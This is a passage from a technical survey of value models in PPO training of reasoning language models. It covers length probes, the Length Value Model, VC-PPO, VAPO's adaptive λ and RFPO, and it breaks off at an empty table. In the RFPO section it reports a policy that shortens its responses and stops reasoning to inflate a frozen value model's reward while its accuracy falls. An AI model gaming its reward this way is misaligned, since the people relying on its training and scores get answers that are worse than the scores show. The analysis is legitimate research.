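If the probe tracks a response as it develops, its estimate of the remaining length should rise when the policy changes course in a way that will lengthen the response. Merzouk and colleagues tested this at the word "Wait", which reasoning models often write just before they correct themselves. They used the smaller Qwen3-4B because the larger models made few mistakes on GSM8K and rarely wrote the word.

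"Wait" appeared 55 times in 1,287 responses. The probe's estimate rose by an average of 72.8 tokens at these points and fell by 0.7 at control tokens. The controls came from similar positions in other responses, so position can't explain the jump. But "wait" tends to come before long continuations in the training data, so the probe may simply have learned to add tokens whenever the word appears. The researchers could not rule this out because they did not match the controls on the token.

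A value model's scalar head could use even that crude association as information about length. However, the probe's absolute estimates were poor in these responses. All 55 cases came from the half of the responses with the largest errors, and in one of them the estimate rose to 277 when about 800 tokens remained.

### Steering and transfer between datasets

The researchers added the probe's direction to Llama's hidden states at layer 24 during generation to test whether it affects what the model writes. Moving the states one way along this direction cut the average GSM8K response from 227 tokens to 155, and moving them the other way lengthened it to 283. The results were erratic at two earlier layers. A moderate push towards longer responses made them shorter at layer 8, and at layer 16 it made 67% of responses reach the length cap.

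The researchers chose layer 24 and the range of strengths after seeing the results. They didn't measure whether the steered answers were correct, or test whether a random direction of the same size would also change length. *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* also found directions whose strength changes the number of reasoning tokens, possibly by changing the logit of the token that ends the reasoning. Neither result shows that a model uses these directions when its hidden states aren't altered.

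A probe that uses a general representation of remaining length should also work on datasets it was not trained on. Probes that Merzouk and colleagues trained on ordinary questions did better on a different dataset than always predicting that dataset's median in 29 of 44 cases. Probes trained on counting did so in only 2 of 28 cases, both when trained on counting up and tested on counting down. A likely reason is that the length of a counting response depends on one number in the prompt, so a probe can rely on any feature that varies with that number. Ordinary questions require a feature that works for many kinds of prompt.

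Even the probes trained on ordinary questions succeeded on GSM8K in only 2 of 6 cases. A value model trained on a narrow set of tasks could similarly learn a length signal that is wrong for other tasks.

### A value model for length alone

The probes show what a simple function can recover from a frozen language model. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Value Model*, instead trained a value model to predict only the remaining length. They added a small two-layer scalar head to a language model, sampled responses from a fixed policy, and gave every token a constant reward of $-(1-\gamma)$. There is no task reward, so returns vary only with the remaining length.

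If $n = T-t$ tokens remain, the discounted return is a geometric series:

$$G_t = -(1-\gamma)\left(1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{n-1}\right) = -(1-\gamma)\,\frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma} = -(1-\gamma^n).$$

The quantity $-(1-\gamma^n)$, where $n$ is the number of remaining tokens, is close to 0 near the end of a response and approaches −1 when many tokens remain. With $\gamma = 0.997$, which the researchers used for the Qwen2.5 models, 200 remaining tokens give $-(1-0.997^{200}) \approx -0.452$, 1,000 give −0.950, and 2,000 give −0.998.

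The difference between 1,000 and 2,000 tokens is thus less than 0.05 on this scale. The researchers chose $\gamma$ so that a response at the 99th percentile of length maps to −0.99. At $\gamma = 0.997$, that is a response of about 1,530 tokens. For Qwen3 models, whose responses can be much longer, they used 0.9998, which maps a response of about 23,000 tokens to −0.99. Training on raw token counts worked less well, partly because a few very long responses stretch the scale.

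For a finished response, inverting the formula gives the exact number of remaining tokens, $n = \log(1+G_t)/\log\gamma$. A value model, however, estimates the average return over many possible continuations. Suppose a partial response is equally likely to end after 100 more tokens or after 3,000. The returns are −0.260 and almost exactly −1, which average −0.630. Inverting the formula for that average gives about 331 tokens, but the expected remaining length is 1,550.

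By Jensen's inequality, the converted figure is below the expected length unless the length is certain, because the return flattens as length increases. The return changes a lot between 100 and 1,500 tokens but hardly changes between 1,500 and 3,000, so very long continuations count for too little in the average.

### How accurate the length estimates are

Zhang and colleagues tested the predictions their model made before a response began, using 64 sampled responses per prompt. The largest version, with 32 billion parameters, had an average relative error of 9.8% on math, 14.9% on code and 17.1% on general instructions. The smallest, with 1.5 billion, had errors of 17.0%, 29.0% and 33.0%.

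These figures overstate how accurately the method predicts the length of a particular response. The researchers averaged the 64 returns and converted the result to tokens as described above, so the score excludes the underestimate and the variation between samples. A separate test on math problems compared predictions with the lengths of individual responses. The error was 26.9% from the prompt alone and 15.1% from partly written responses, compared with 32.6% and 26.7% for earlier methods that predict length from hidden states and token uncertainty.

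The estimates are accurate enough to change response length by influencing which token is chosen next. When the researchers raised the probabilities of tokens with shorter predicted continuations, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model still solved about 63% of GSM8K problems at roughly 200 tokens per response. It solved about 6% when responses were cut off to reach the same average length, but this is a weak baseline because a cut-off response automatically counts as wrong. In a fairer comparison, a 7-billion-parameter model that was told its token budget and held to it reached 81.0% accuracy at an average of 198 tokens. With guidance from the length value model, accuracy was 86.3% at an average of 192 tokens.

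The researchers also listed the tokens where the model's TD errors were largest. They associate "wait", "think" and "try" with longer continuations, and "therefore" and "clearly" with shorter ones, which would fit the jump that Merzouk and colleagues found. But the lists are only suggestive, because the researchers' text links positive errors to longer continuations, while their formula gives a negative error when a response turns out longer than expected.

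### How averaging the loss can distort a value model

Zhang and colleagues averaged the squared error over all tokens in a batch. They warn against averaging within each response first, because a token's weight would then depend on a length not yet known when the model writes that token. Suppose a prompt leads equally often to responses of 100 and 300 tokens. If each response had the same total weight, a token in the long response would count a third as much as a token in the short one, so the estimate at the prompt would be biased towards the shorter length.

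The same problem can affect a value model that predicts correctness. If the short response is always right and the long one always wrong, the true value at the prompt is 0.5, but averaging within responses would raise the estimate to 0.75.

### Using the length value model in PPO

An appendix to *Length Value Model* describes two ways to use the model in PPO. One makes response length part of the goal. An ordinary value model supplies an advantage for the task reward, the length value model supplies another for the cost per token, and PPO adds them:

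$$\hat{A}^{\text{total}}_t = \hat{A}^{\text{task}}_t + s\,\hat{A}^{\text{len}}_t.$$

A positive $s$ favours shorter responses, and a negative $s$ favours longer ones. According to Zhang and colleagues, this has an advantage over a single penalty at the end of the response, because each token gets its own feedback on how it changed the expected length.

The alternative, which is meant to leave the goal unchanged, adds $\beta\left(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right)$ to the reward at each token, where $\Phi$ is the estimate of a frozen length value model and $\beta$ here sets the strength of the extra reward. If the task reward has the same discount $\gamma$, the intermediate terms cancel and the additions sum to $-\beta\Phi(s_0)$. This sum depends only on the prompt, so it can't favour one response over another.

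Language model training usually has no discount on the task reward, and then the terms no longer cancel. An exact length value model satisfies

$$\Phi(s_t) = -(1-\gamma) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t],$$

so the extra reward averages $\beta(1-\gamma)$ at every token. With $\gamma = 0.997$ and $\beta = 1$, a policy whose responses average 300 tokens would collect 0.9 in extra reward, enough to rival the reward of 1 for a correct answer. A method meant to be neutral would thus pay for length. Using $\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$ instead would restore the cancellation.

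Zhang and colleagues had not tried either method in training. They also note that the estimates apply to the policy that generated the training responses. Reinforcement learning changes the policy, so a frozen length value model could become less accurate as training goes on.

### The missing test on ordinary value models

These results don't show that an ordinary value model encodes remaining length. Merzouk and colleagues probed language models that can serve as policies, and Zhang and colleagues deliberately trained a value model on length. Training a value model to predict reward could preserve the length information, strengthen it or gradually overwrite it.

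Searches of the literature up to December 2026 found no study that probes the hidden states of an ordinary PPO value model for the number of remaining tokens. The closest work examines value estimates instead of hidden states. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) reports that the estimates varied with token position in a value model initialized from a reward model. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a trained value model scored longer responses lower.

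A probe's accuracy also depends on which layers it uses. Merzouk and colleagues gave their main probe the states from every layer, but a scalar head normally gets only the last layer's. When they probed the layers of Qwen3-4B separately, the error fell through the middle of the network and then levelled off, so the last layer still carries length information. But every single-layer probe did worse than the one that used all layers.

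A successful probe on a value model could also be misleading, because harder problems tend to produce longer responses and more failures. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) measured this on competition math with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model. At higher reasoning settings, response length correlated more strongly with human ratings of difficulty and correlated negatively with success. The hidden states of a value model that encoded only difficulty would therefore still predict length to some extent.

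A good test would compare partial responses to the same prompt that have the same token position and the same chance of success but different remaining lengths. Researchers can estimate both the chance of success and the remaining length by sampling many continuations from each partial response. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) already uses such samples to check whether a PPO value model's estimates move in the right direction. If a probe could still predict remaining length in the matched responses, difficulty and position would not explain the prediction. To test whether the scalar head uses this information, researchers could then remove the probe's direction from the hidden states and see whether the value estimate changes.

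## A value model that made early tokens look too good

A value model can change response length even if nobody knows what its hidden states encode. Yuan, Yue and colleagues at ByteDance describe such a case in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025). CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. The team trained a language model with PPO on competition mathematics, and its responses became shorter and less accurate. They traced both changes to the value model and proposed two repairs, which together make up value-calibrated PPO (VC-PPO).

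### Shorter responses and lower accuracy

The researchers first fine-tuned the policy, Qwen2.5-32B, on a few dozen examples so that it would write its reasoning between special tags. The training problems came mostly from past years of AIME, an American mathematics competition, and the test problems came from its two most recent years. The verifier scored only the final answer, giving 1 if it was correct and −1 if it was wrong. The researchers used no KL penalty. Following common practice, they set λ to 0.95 and started the value model from a reward model's weights.

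Soon after training began, response length dropped sharply and AIME accuracy fell with it. *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up paper from the same company, reports that the policy in such a run ends up answering directly, without reasoning.

Yuan and colleagues argue that the verifier is unlikely to prefer any length, so the shortening must come from the advantages. Their argument leaves out the context limit, which was about 8,000 or 16,000 tokens in their experiments. A response that runs out of space before its answer is presumably marked wrong, which rewards shorter responses. But the limit is unlikely to be the main cause, because the collapse disappeared once they pretrained the value model.

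### How low estimates inflate advantages

A reward model learns to score only complete responses, so its training doesn't determine what it outputs at earlier tokens. Yuan and colleagues suggest that it scores earlier prefixes lower because they are less complete, and their plot of value estimates against token position shows this pattern.

With a single final reward and no KL penalty, a correct estimate can't rise predictably from one token to the next. Here it did, so the TD errors $V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$ were positive on average, whether or not the tokens were any good. If the estimate rises by $g$ at every token, GAE gives a token far from the end an advantage of

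$$g\,(1 + \lambda + \lambda^2 + \dots) = \frac{g}{1-\lambda},$$

which is $20g$ at λ = 0.95. A rise of 0.002 per token therefore adds 0.04 to the advantage.

The researchers' second plot shows that advantages were highest for the earliest tokens. They attribute this to bias accumulating along the response. But at λ = 0.95, the accumulation fades within a few dozen tokens, so if the value estimates had risen steadily, tokens 500 and 5,000 places from the end would have had nearly the same advantage. The measured pattern suggests that the estimates rose fastest near the start.

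### Why high early advantages don't explain early stopping

Yuan and colleagues say that the high advantages make the policy favour early tokens, and that this shortens its responses. They did not test this step, and it doesn't follow from the plots, because long responses have early tokens too. If every possible token at a given position gets the same extra advantage, the extra cancels on average, as a baseline does. The policy learns to stop sooner only if stopping gets a higher advantage than continuing from the same prefix.

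Low value estimates can produce that difference when λ is below 1. Suppose the value estimate at an early prefix is −3 and rises by 0.002 per token. If the policy stops there with a wrong answer, it receives a reward of −1, and the advantage of stopping is −1 − (−3) = 2. If it continues for another 500 tokens, the final reward has almost no weight at λ = 0.95, and the advantage of continuing is only about 0.04.

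With λ = 1 and the same value model, continuing would get an advantage of 2 if the final answer is wrong and 4 if it is right, so stopping early with a wrong answer would never get a higher advantage than continuing. The harm comes from comparing the actual reward for stopping with an underestimate of the reward for continuing.

This mechanism requires the early estimates to be lower than the reward for a short answer, which means below −1 if that answer is always wrong. Estimates that low are plausible for a value model copied from a reward model, since *VAPO* gives −4 to 4 as an example of a reward model's range. A direct test would compare the advantages of tokens that end the reasoning with those of other tokens at the same positions. Yuan and colleagues averaged over all tokens at each position, so their plot can't show this difference.

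| Step in the explanation | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Early prefixes get lower value estimates | Measured |
| The cause is that reward models learn to score only finished responses | Inferred from how reward models are trained |
| Early tokens get higher advantages | Measured, and expected from the GAE formula |
| High early advantages make the policy end its responses sooner | Inferred, and incomplete as stated |
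| Shorter reasoning lowers accuracy | Inferred, because the two fell together |
| Pretraining the value model prevents the collapse | Measured |

The change in length also bears on the theory of Fatemi and colleagues, who argue that PPO with λ below 1 lengthens responses when the reward is negative. The problems were hard, so most training answers were probably wrong, yet the responses became shorter. Fatemi and colleagues' proof assumes that the reward minus the last value estimate has the same sign as the reward. This assumption fails for wrong answers if the last estimate is below −1.

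### How λ removes the final reward from the targets

The other fault concerns how the value model learns during PPO. Some implementations compute its regression targets with the same λ as the policy's advantages. With one final reward and no discount, the target at token $t$ is

$$\lambda^{T-t-1} R + (1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{T-t-1} \lambda^{k-1} V(s_{t+k}).$$

The weight on the real reward is multiplied by λ for every token between $t$ and the end. At λ = 0.95, it halves about every 14 tokens. The weight is $0.95^{100} \approx 0.006$ for a token 100 places before the last one, and about $5 \times 10^{-23}$ for a token 1,000 places before it.

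The rest of the weight goes to the value model's own estimates at later tokens, so for most of a long response the model is trained to match its own later estimates. If its initial estimates are too low, the targets are too low as well, and training corrects the estimates only slowly.

At λ = 0.95, the value estimates in the target come on average from about 20 tokens ahead. If each round of training carried correct information back that far, it would take roughly 50 rounds to cross a 1,000-token response and 500 to cross a 10,000-token one. The information could spread faster in practice because the network shares its weights across positions, but targets that depend on the network's own output tend to be unstable. At λ = 1 the problem disappears because the target at every token is the final reward.

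### Two repairs

The first fix is value pretraining. Before PPO begins, the researchers sample responses from a fixed policy and use them to train the value model with λ = 1. They then start PPO with the resulting value model weights.

VC-PPO's second fix, decoupled GAE, uses one λ for the value model's targets and another for the policy's advantages. It sets λ to 1 for the value model, to preserve the final reward, and below 1 for the policy, to reduce noise.

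With value pretraining, response length no longer collapsed. After 100 steps of PPO, AIME accuracy was 20.6% with 50 steps of value pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. The researchers suspect overfitting at 150 steps.

The pretraining loss fell quickly at first, then more slowly. Yuan and colleagues interpret the fast part as the value model adjusting to the range of the rewards, and the slow part as it learning which partial responses are promising. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) suggests that correcting the range can be enough to prevent a collapse. In its experiments with a phone-operating agent, the policy's performance collapsed immediately when the value model was randomly initialized. Either a warm-up phase or setting the initial bias of the value model's output to 0.1 prevented this. The result concerns performance, so it isn't specific evidence about response length.

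The main comparisons in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* used a context of 8,000 tokens:

| Method | λ for the policy | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 0.95 | 5.6% |
| GRPO | no value model | 35.8% |
| VC-PPO | 0.9 | 34.3% |
| VC-PPO | 0.95 | 41.3% |
| VC-PPO | 0.99 | 41.9% |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 29.4% |

The paper's headline result is a rise from 5.6% to 49.0%, but this compares ordinary PPO at 8,000 tokens with VC-PPO at 16,000. The results table lists the VC-PPO score as 48.8%. With 8,000 tokens for both, the rise is from 5.6% to 41.9%. GRPO scored 38.9% at 16,000 tokens. VC-PPO's lead over GRPO was 6 to 10 percentage points, much smaller than its lead over ordinary PPO, which had collapsed.

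The paper says that removing either repair lowers performance, but its table of components has no row without value pretraining. The row without decoupled GAE has the same AIME accuracy, 29.4%, as VC-PPO with λ = 1 for the policy. This suggests that the researchers set λ to 1 for both the policy and the value model in that row. If so, they never tested a pretrained value model that kept training with λ = 0.95, and the table doesn't show how much damage the decaying reward does on its own.

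*VAPO* fills part of this gap. It adds five changes to the two repairs and tests the method with each of the seven removed in turn. The full method scored 60 on AIME 2024. Without value pretraining, it collapsed in the same way as ordinary PPO and reached only 11. Without decoupled GAE, it scored 33, which the paper attributes to the decay of the reward signal. Decoupled GAE therefore doesn't prevent the collapse without value pretraining, but it still improves the score when pretraining is used. Neither paper's ablation tables show how much scores vary between runs of the same setting, but differences this large are unlikely to be noise alone.

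### What pretraining teaches about long responses

Value pretraining can also teach the value model a link between length and failure that later stops being true. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) examined this risk in *S3AC* with a 35-billion-parameter model. Among responses longer than 24,000 tokens, only 5.0% of those from the initial policy were correct, compared with 61.8% after 1,600 gradient steps. A value model trained only on the initial policy's responses would likely predict that long responses fail, and would have to unlearn this as the policy improved.

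Shen and colleagues therefore pretrained a value model on responses from policies of different strengths. Early in PPO, its estimates were more accurate than those of a value model pretrained only on the initial policy's responses, and the policy learned faster. The gap in accuracy narrowed as the other value model adapted. The two versions used different amounts of data, so the wider mix of responses may not fully explain the improvement. The comparison also did not test directly whether the first value model rated long responses too low.

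### Does an arbitrary value function add bias?

To justify separate λ values, Yuan and colleagues argue from a derivation that any value function can be used without further biasing the policy gradient. They write the advantage as a weighted average of multi-step returns minus the baseline $V(s_t)$. Each return sums the rewards over the next few tokens and adds a value estimate unless it reaches the end of the response. They then drop the baseline, which is correct because a baseline adds nothing to the policy gradient on average.

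But the derivation covers the value model only as a baseline, which is its whole role at λ = 1. When λ is below 1, the value model's estimates also enter the returns. When the reward comes only at the end, each return that stops earlier is just the value estimate at a later token, and at λ = 0.95 these estimates have almost all the weight for tokens far from the end.

The collapse in response length is also hard to reconcile with the claim that any value function is harmless at λ = 0.95. If the claim were true, a poorly initialized value model could add noise to training but could not systematically shorten responses.

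Despite the error in the argument, a narrower version of the claim holds and still supports decoupled GAE. GAE doesn't require the value model to learn with the same λ that the policy uses, so using different values of λ creates no new kind of bias. Training the value model on real returns should even reduce the existing bias, because it makes the value estimates more accurate.

In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) provide independent evidence about the role of λ. They trained Qwen2.5 models with ordinary PPO at λ = 1, starting the value model from the base language model with a random output head and no value pretraining. Responses grew longer during training and accuracy improved. In a comparison run at λ = 0.95, the reward rose slowly and response length was unstable. The difference is consistent with a poor value model, whose errors bias the update only when λ is below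 1.

VC-PPO did worse at λ = 1 than at 0.95, which seems to contradict this result. This is probably because its value model was accurate enough by then that the lower noise at 0.95 outweighed the remaining bias. Hu and colleagues also started from a base model instead of a reward model, so λ isn't the only difference between their experiment and the one that originally collapsed.

### A λ that depends on response length

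A fixed λ gives the policy about the same look-ahead, 20 tokens at λ = 0.95, whether a response has 200 tokens or 20,000. *VAPO* instead sets the policy's λ separately for each response, according to its length $l$:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha l}.$$

The weights $1 + \lambda + \lambda^2 + \dots$ then sum to about $\alpha l$, so the look-ahead is a fixed fraction of the response. *VAPO* uses $\alpha = 0.05$, or 5% of the response. Without scaling the look-ahead to response length, it scored 45 on AIME instead of 60.

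*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) points out that for long responses the weight of the final reward at the first token approaches $e^{-1/\alpha}$, regardless of length. At $\alpha = 0.05$ this is about $2 \times 10^{-9}$, so the final reward still contributes almost nothing directly to learning at early tokens. Shen and colleagues use $\alpha = 1.5$, which gives a weight of about 0.51.

| Response length | λ at α = 0.05 | Reward weight 100 tokens before the end | Reward weight at the first token | The same at α = 1.5 |
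|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.95 | 0.006 | about $10^{-9}$ | 0.51 |
| 2,000 | 0.99 | 0.37 | about $2 \times 10^{-9}$ | 0.51 |
| 10,000 | 0.998 | 0.82 | about $2 \times 10^{-9}$ | 0.51 |

With *VAPO*'s setting, the adaptive λ lets the final reward affect more tokens in long responses, but mainly those near the end. The advantages of early tokens still depend almost entirely on the value model, which may be one reason the method fails so badly without value pretraining. For responses shorter than 400 tokens, λ is lower than the usual 0.95.

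Making λ depend on length can also introduce a length effect. GAE with an exact value model is unbiased for a fixed λ, but here λ depends on the final length, which later tokens help determine. Suppose a partial response has an exact value of 0.5, and 50 tokens later it turns into either a success totaling 200 tokens or a failure totaling 2,000, with equal probability. The TD error at that point is either +0.5 or −0.5.

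At $\alpha = 0.05$, λ is 0.9 for the short response and 0.99 for the long one. The later success adds only $0.9^{50} \times 0.5 \approx 0.003$ to the current token's advantage, while the later failure subtracts $0.99^{50} \times 0.5 \approx 0.30$. On average, the current token's estimated advantage is about −0.15, although its true advantage is zero. If the successes were long and the failures short, the error would be positive. An adaptive λ gives too much weight to later events in long responses. A larger $\alpha$ reduces this error, but it is unclear how much the error matters in real training.

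### Repeated updates as a rival explanation

Li and colleagues argue that PPO is unstable on long reasoning because of the common practice of updating the policy several times on the same batch of responses, not because of the value model. In their account, these repeated noisy steps can move the policy far in the wrong direction. They instead update once per batch, averaging over many responses. They developed this method while working on reward-free policy optimization (RFPO), which uses a trained value model's scores as the reward.

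Their evidence comes from 74 of their own PPO and RFPO runs on mathematical reasoning. They counted a run as a failure if the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over possible next tokens, fell below 0.35 times or rose above 1.8 times its starting level. Of the 29 runs with several updates per batch, 23 (79%) failed, compared with 8 of the 45 runs (18%) with a single update per batch.

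The runs also differed in their starting policy, response cap, clipping range and reward, so the gap between 79% and 18% does not measure the effect of repeated updates alone. The researchers checked two of these differences, starting policy and clipping range. There were multi-update failures from three different starting policies, and all eight multi-update runs with the final recipe's clipping range failed.

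The effects of batch size and reward are harder to separate from the effect of the number of updates. All 25 single-update runs with 1,024 responses per batch were stable, but this group also contains the runs with the final version of the RFPO reward. The other 20 single-update runs used smaller batches, and 8 of them failed, none of which used the final reward. The record also leaves out every run that stopped before 60 steps, including all three with 16 updates per batch.

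Hu and colleagues provide some independent support. In their comparison, one policy update per batch did better than several on both reward and response length. Their main runs used one update, so their success without value pretraining fits both explanations.

However, Li and colleagues' results don't test the explanation behind VC-PPO. They judge failure by entropy, so a run whose responses became much shorter could still count as stable. Their recipe also sets λ to 1 and trains the value model alone for the first 30 steps, which already addresses much of what VC-PPO is meant to repair. They report no comparison with a lower λ or a different starting point for the value model.

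Other results show that repeated updates don't always make training unstable. *VAPO* samples 8,192 responses per batch and uses mini-batches of 512. If the mini-batch size is counted in responses, the policy gets 16 updates per batch, yet the paper reports no crashes across several runs. Shen and colleagues made eight policy updates per batch and trained their 35-billion-parameter model for 1,600 gradient steps without a collapse. They used the VC-PPO repairs, an adaptive λ, and safeguards that limit or discard updates when the policy has moved too far from the one that generated the responses.

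They also trained the same model with two methods that have no value model, using one response per prompt. Both improved at first and then declined. Response length grew rapidly with REINFORCE++, while responses with FlashREINFORCE became shorter as accuracy fell.

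## A value model that scored longer answers lower

RFPO (Li et al., September 2026) trains a value model with ordinary PPO, freezes it, and uses its score at the end of each response as the reward. The policy can then train without a verifier.

Length dependence is more dangerous when the value model provides the reward. If a value model that scores long responses lower is used only as a baseline at λ = 1, it adds noise to the policy gradient but does not bias it. If its score is the reward, it trains the policy to write shorter responses. Li and colleagues therefore measured the length dependence closely and tested several ways of removing it.

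### From ordinary PPO to a frozen reward

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter language model, on about 45,000 worked solutions to mathematics problems. They made the value model by copying the fine-tuned model and adding a new scalar head. They then trained it for 800 steps of PPO, during which a verifier marked 563,200 responses. Because λ was 1, the value model's output should approximate the probability of a correct answer.

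The approximation was good but not exact. Across responses from ten versions of the policy, about 8% of the final value model's scores fell below 0 or above 1. Earlier versions of the value model ranked responses almost as well, but their scores were on a quite different scale. After 300 steps, more than half of the scores were outside the 0 to 1 range.

In the RFPO runs, the frozen value model's score at the last token provides the reward, and its scores at earlier tokens provide the baseline. The value model scores responses that reach the 5,120-token generation cap like any others.

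### Scores fall with length even when the outcome is the same

To measure the length dependence, the researchers had the starting policy write 32 responses to each of 512 problems. The average score fell from 0.88 in the shortest tenth of responses to 0.13 among those that reached the length cap. Accuracy fell similarly, from 0.92 to 0.14, which means much of the drop in scores reflects a real difference in correctness.

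The researchers then separated correct responses from wrong ones. Among correct responses, the average score fell from 0.92 for the shortest to 0.61 for the longest that finished before the cap. Among wrong ones, it fell from 0.37 to 0.17. Differences between problems don't fully explain this, because score and length still had a correlation of −0.43 among responses to the same problem with the same outcome. Li and colleagues call this remaining trend a length bias.

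These scores all come from the last token, where the remaining length is zero and the token position equals the total length. The finding is therefore about how much the policy has already written, or something correlated with it, such as repeated checking. It doesn't show that the value model predicts the remaining length.

### Why a calibrated value model would show the same trend

A predictor is calibrated if, among responses that it scores at 0.7, 70% are correct. A calibrated value model that can't fully verify an answer should use length as evidence, because long responses are more often wrong. As a result, longer responses get lower scores even when correct and incorrect responses are looked at separately.

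Consider an invented value model that detects signs of a correct answer in 80% of correct responses and, mistakenly, in 20% of wrong ones. Short responses are correct 90% of the time and long ones 30%. Bayes' rule then gives these scores:

| | Short responses | Long responses |
|---|---|---|
| Share that are correct | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Score when the answer looks right | 0.97 | 0.63 |
| Score when the answer looks wrong | 0.69 | 0.10 |
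| Average score among correct responses | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| Average score among wrong responses | 0.75 | 0.20 |

Every score in the table is the true probability of success given the available evidence. But correct responses get much lower scores on average if they are long, because long responses are less likely to succeed and the value model's input doesn't include the verdict.

This follows from a general result about scores that estimate, for example, how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Such a score might be calibrated within each group, give people with a positive outcome the same average score in every group, and do the same for people with a negative outcome. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves that a score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the outcome is equally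 common in every group. Here the groups are length bands, and accuracies of 0.92 and 0.14 are far from equal. An imperfect value model that is calibrated within each band must therefore give different average scores in different bands to correct responses, to wrong ones, or to both.

Comparing attempts at the same problem doesn't avoid this difficulty if longer attempts fail more often, and *ShorterBetter* (2025) gives evidence that they do. It sampled ten responses to each of 150 mathematics problems and kept the problems with both correct and wrong responses. Wrong responses were longer by an average of 5,541 tokens for a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and 5,910 for a 7-billion-parameter one. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found the same association among responses that finished well before the generation limit, so the limit isn't the only reason that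 long responses fail.

Li and colleagues' averages are also close to what calibration would require. The value model's average score was 0.04 below the actual accuracy in the shortest tenth of responses and 0.01 below at the cap, so if anything it underrated the short responses more. But close averages don't prove calibration at every score. A better test would compare the accuracy of long and short responses with the same score. If the long ones were correct more often, the value model would be underrating them.

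When the researchers adjusted the scores for length, the AUC fell from 0.959 to 0.941. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct response scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so the adjustment removed some useful evidence along with any error. In contrast, the length corrections in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) made nearly all of 33 reward models more accurate at picking the better of two responses, which suggests that much of those models' length preference was a mistake.

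### When holding the outcome fixed is the right test

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) analyzes predictors whose output would stay the same if only an irrelevant feature of the text changed. What to expect from such a predictor depends on how the text and the outcome are related.

If the outcome shapes the text, as a reviewer's opinion of a film shapes the review, such a predictor's score should be independent of the feature among texts with the same outcome. Li and colleagues apply this condition to length. If the text determines the outcome, and a common cause links the feature to the outcome, the score should be independent of the feature across all texts, whatever their outcomes.

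Mathematics responses are closer to the second case. The final answer in the text determines the verifier's mark, and the problem's difficulty affects both length and correctness. A value model unaffected by length would then show no overall length trend, even though accuracy has a very strong one, so it would be a worse predictor. The trend within each outcome is not the right measure of how much a value model depends on length.

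An experiment could lengthen a response without changing its reasoning or answer to test whether extra text alone lowers a value model's score. *U-Space* (2026) used this method on measures of a language model's uncertainty, forcing the model to produce longer and longer counting sequences before the same answer. Some measures rose with length and others fell, depending on how they combined information across tokens.

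Li and colleagues have a practical reason for calling the trend a bias. The policy controls the length of its responses, so it could shorten them to raise its score without making them correct. A score that is accurate for the policy that supplied the value model's training data can become inaccurate once another policy trains to maximize it. "Bias" is a fair name for this incentive, but the measurements don't show that the value model was wrong about long responses before that training began.

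The researchers tested one model family, at one size, on mathematics, so it is unknown how far the pattern extends to other models and tasks. Length predicts correctness unusually well in mathematics. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) used length alone to predict correctness for eight models. The AUC ranged from 0.757 to 0.965 on mathematics problems with open-ended answers, but from 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions. A value model that learned to rely on length in mathematics could therefore be badly calibrated on other tasks.

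### Offsets for length and a threshold

The researchers convert the value model's score into a reward in two steps. They subtract an offset that depends on the response's length, then give 1 if the result exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise:

$$\hat{r} = \mathbf{1}\left[V_\phi(s_T) - b(T) > \tau\right].$$

Here $s_T$ is the full response, $b(T)$ is the offset for a response of $T$ tokens, and $\tau$ is the threshold. They fit $b$ and $\tau$ on 512 responses from the starting policy, 53.5% of which were correct, and keep both fixed during training.

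To find the offsets, they divide these responses into ten equal groups by length. For each group, they subtract the average score of all correct responses from the average score of the group's correct responses, do the same for the wrong responses, and average the two differences. For example, if correct responses in the longest group score 0.15 below the average for all correct responses, and wrong ones score 0.09 below the average for all wrong responses, the offset is −0.12. Subtracting it raises every score in that group by 0.12, so a long response with a score of 0.45 becomes 0.57.

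This method never compares correct responses with wrong ones, so it keeps most of the gap between lengths that comes from different success rates. The threshold is 0.5215, chosen so that 53.5% of the 512 responses get a reward of 1, the same share that are correct. The resulting rewards agreed with the verifier on 93.4% of the responses.

A single offset can't remove the trend from both correct and wrong responses. In the larger sample, the score fell by about 0.31 among correct responses but only 0.20 among wrong ones, so an offset near the middle corrects too little for correct responses and too much for wrong ones. After the correction, the correlation between score and length went from −0.58 to −0.26 among correct responses. Among wrong ones, it went from −0.32 to +0.22, so long wrong answers now tended to score higher than short ones.

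### Training on the score itself

Using the raw score as the reward, with no offsets or threshold, had the largest effect. Response length fell by 73% within 100 steps as the policy stopped reasoning. Accuracy on held-out problems had fallen by 17 percentage points by then, and by 32 after 230 steps. The average score rose from 0.19 above the true success rate to 0.70 above it.

That run used an earlier policy and value model and a cap of 8,192 tokens. Its value model was already overestimating success by 0.19 at the start, so the 73% figure can't be compared directly with the later runs. When the researchers repeated the experiment with the final pair of models, responses again became shorter, but only by 35.2% in 87 steps.

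They then kept the continuous score as the reward and varied the strength of the length correction. They measured this strength as the typical spread of the offsets among responses to the same prompt, divided by the score gap between correct and wrong responses. The policy started at 21.2% on AIME 2026, and PPO with a verifier peaked at 25.0%.

| Correction strength | Training steps | Change in length | Peak AIME accuracy | Final AIME accuracy |
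|---|---|---|---|---|
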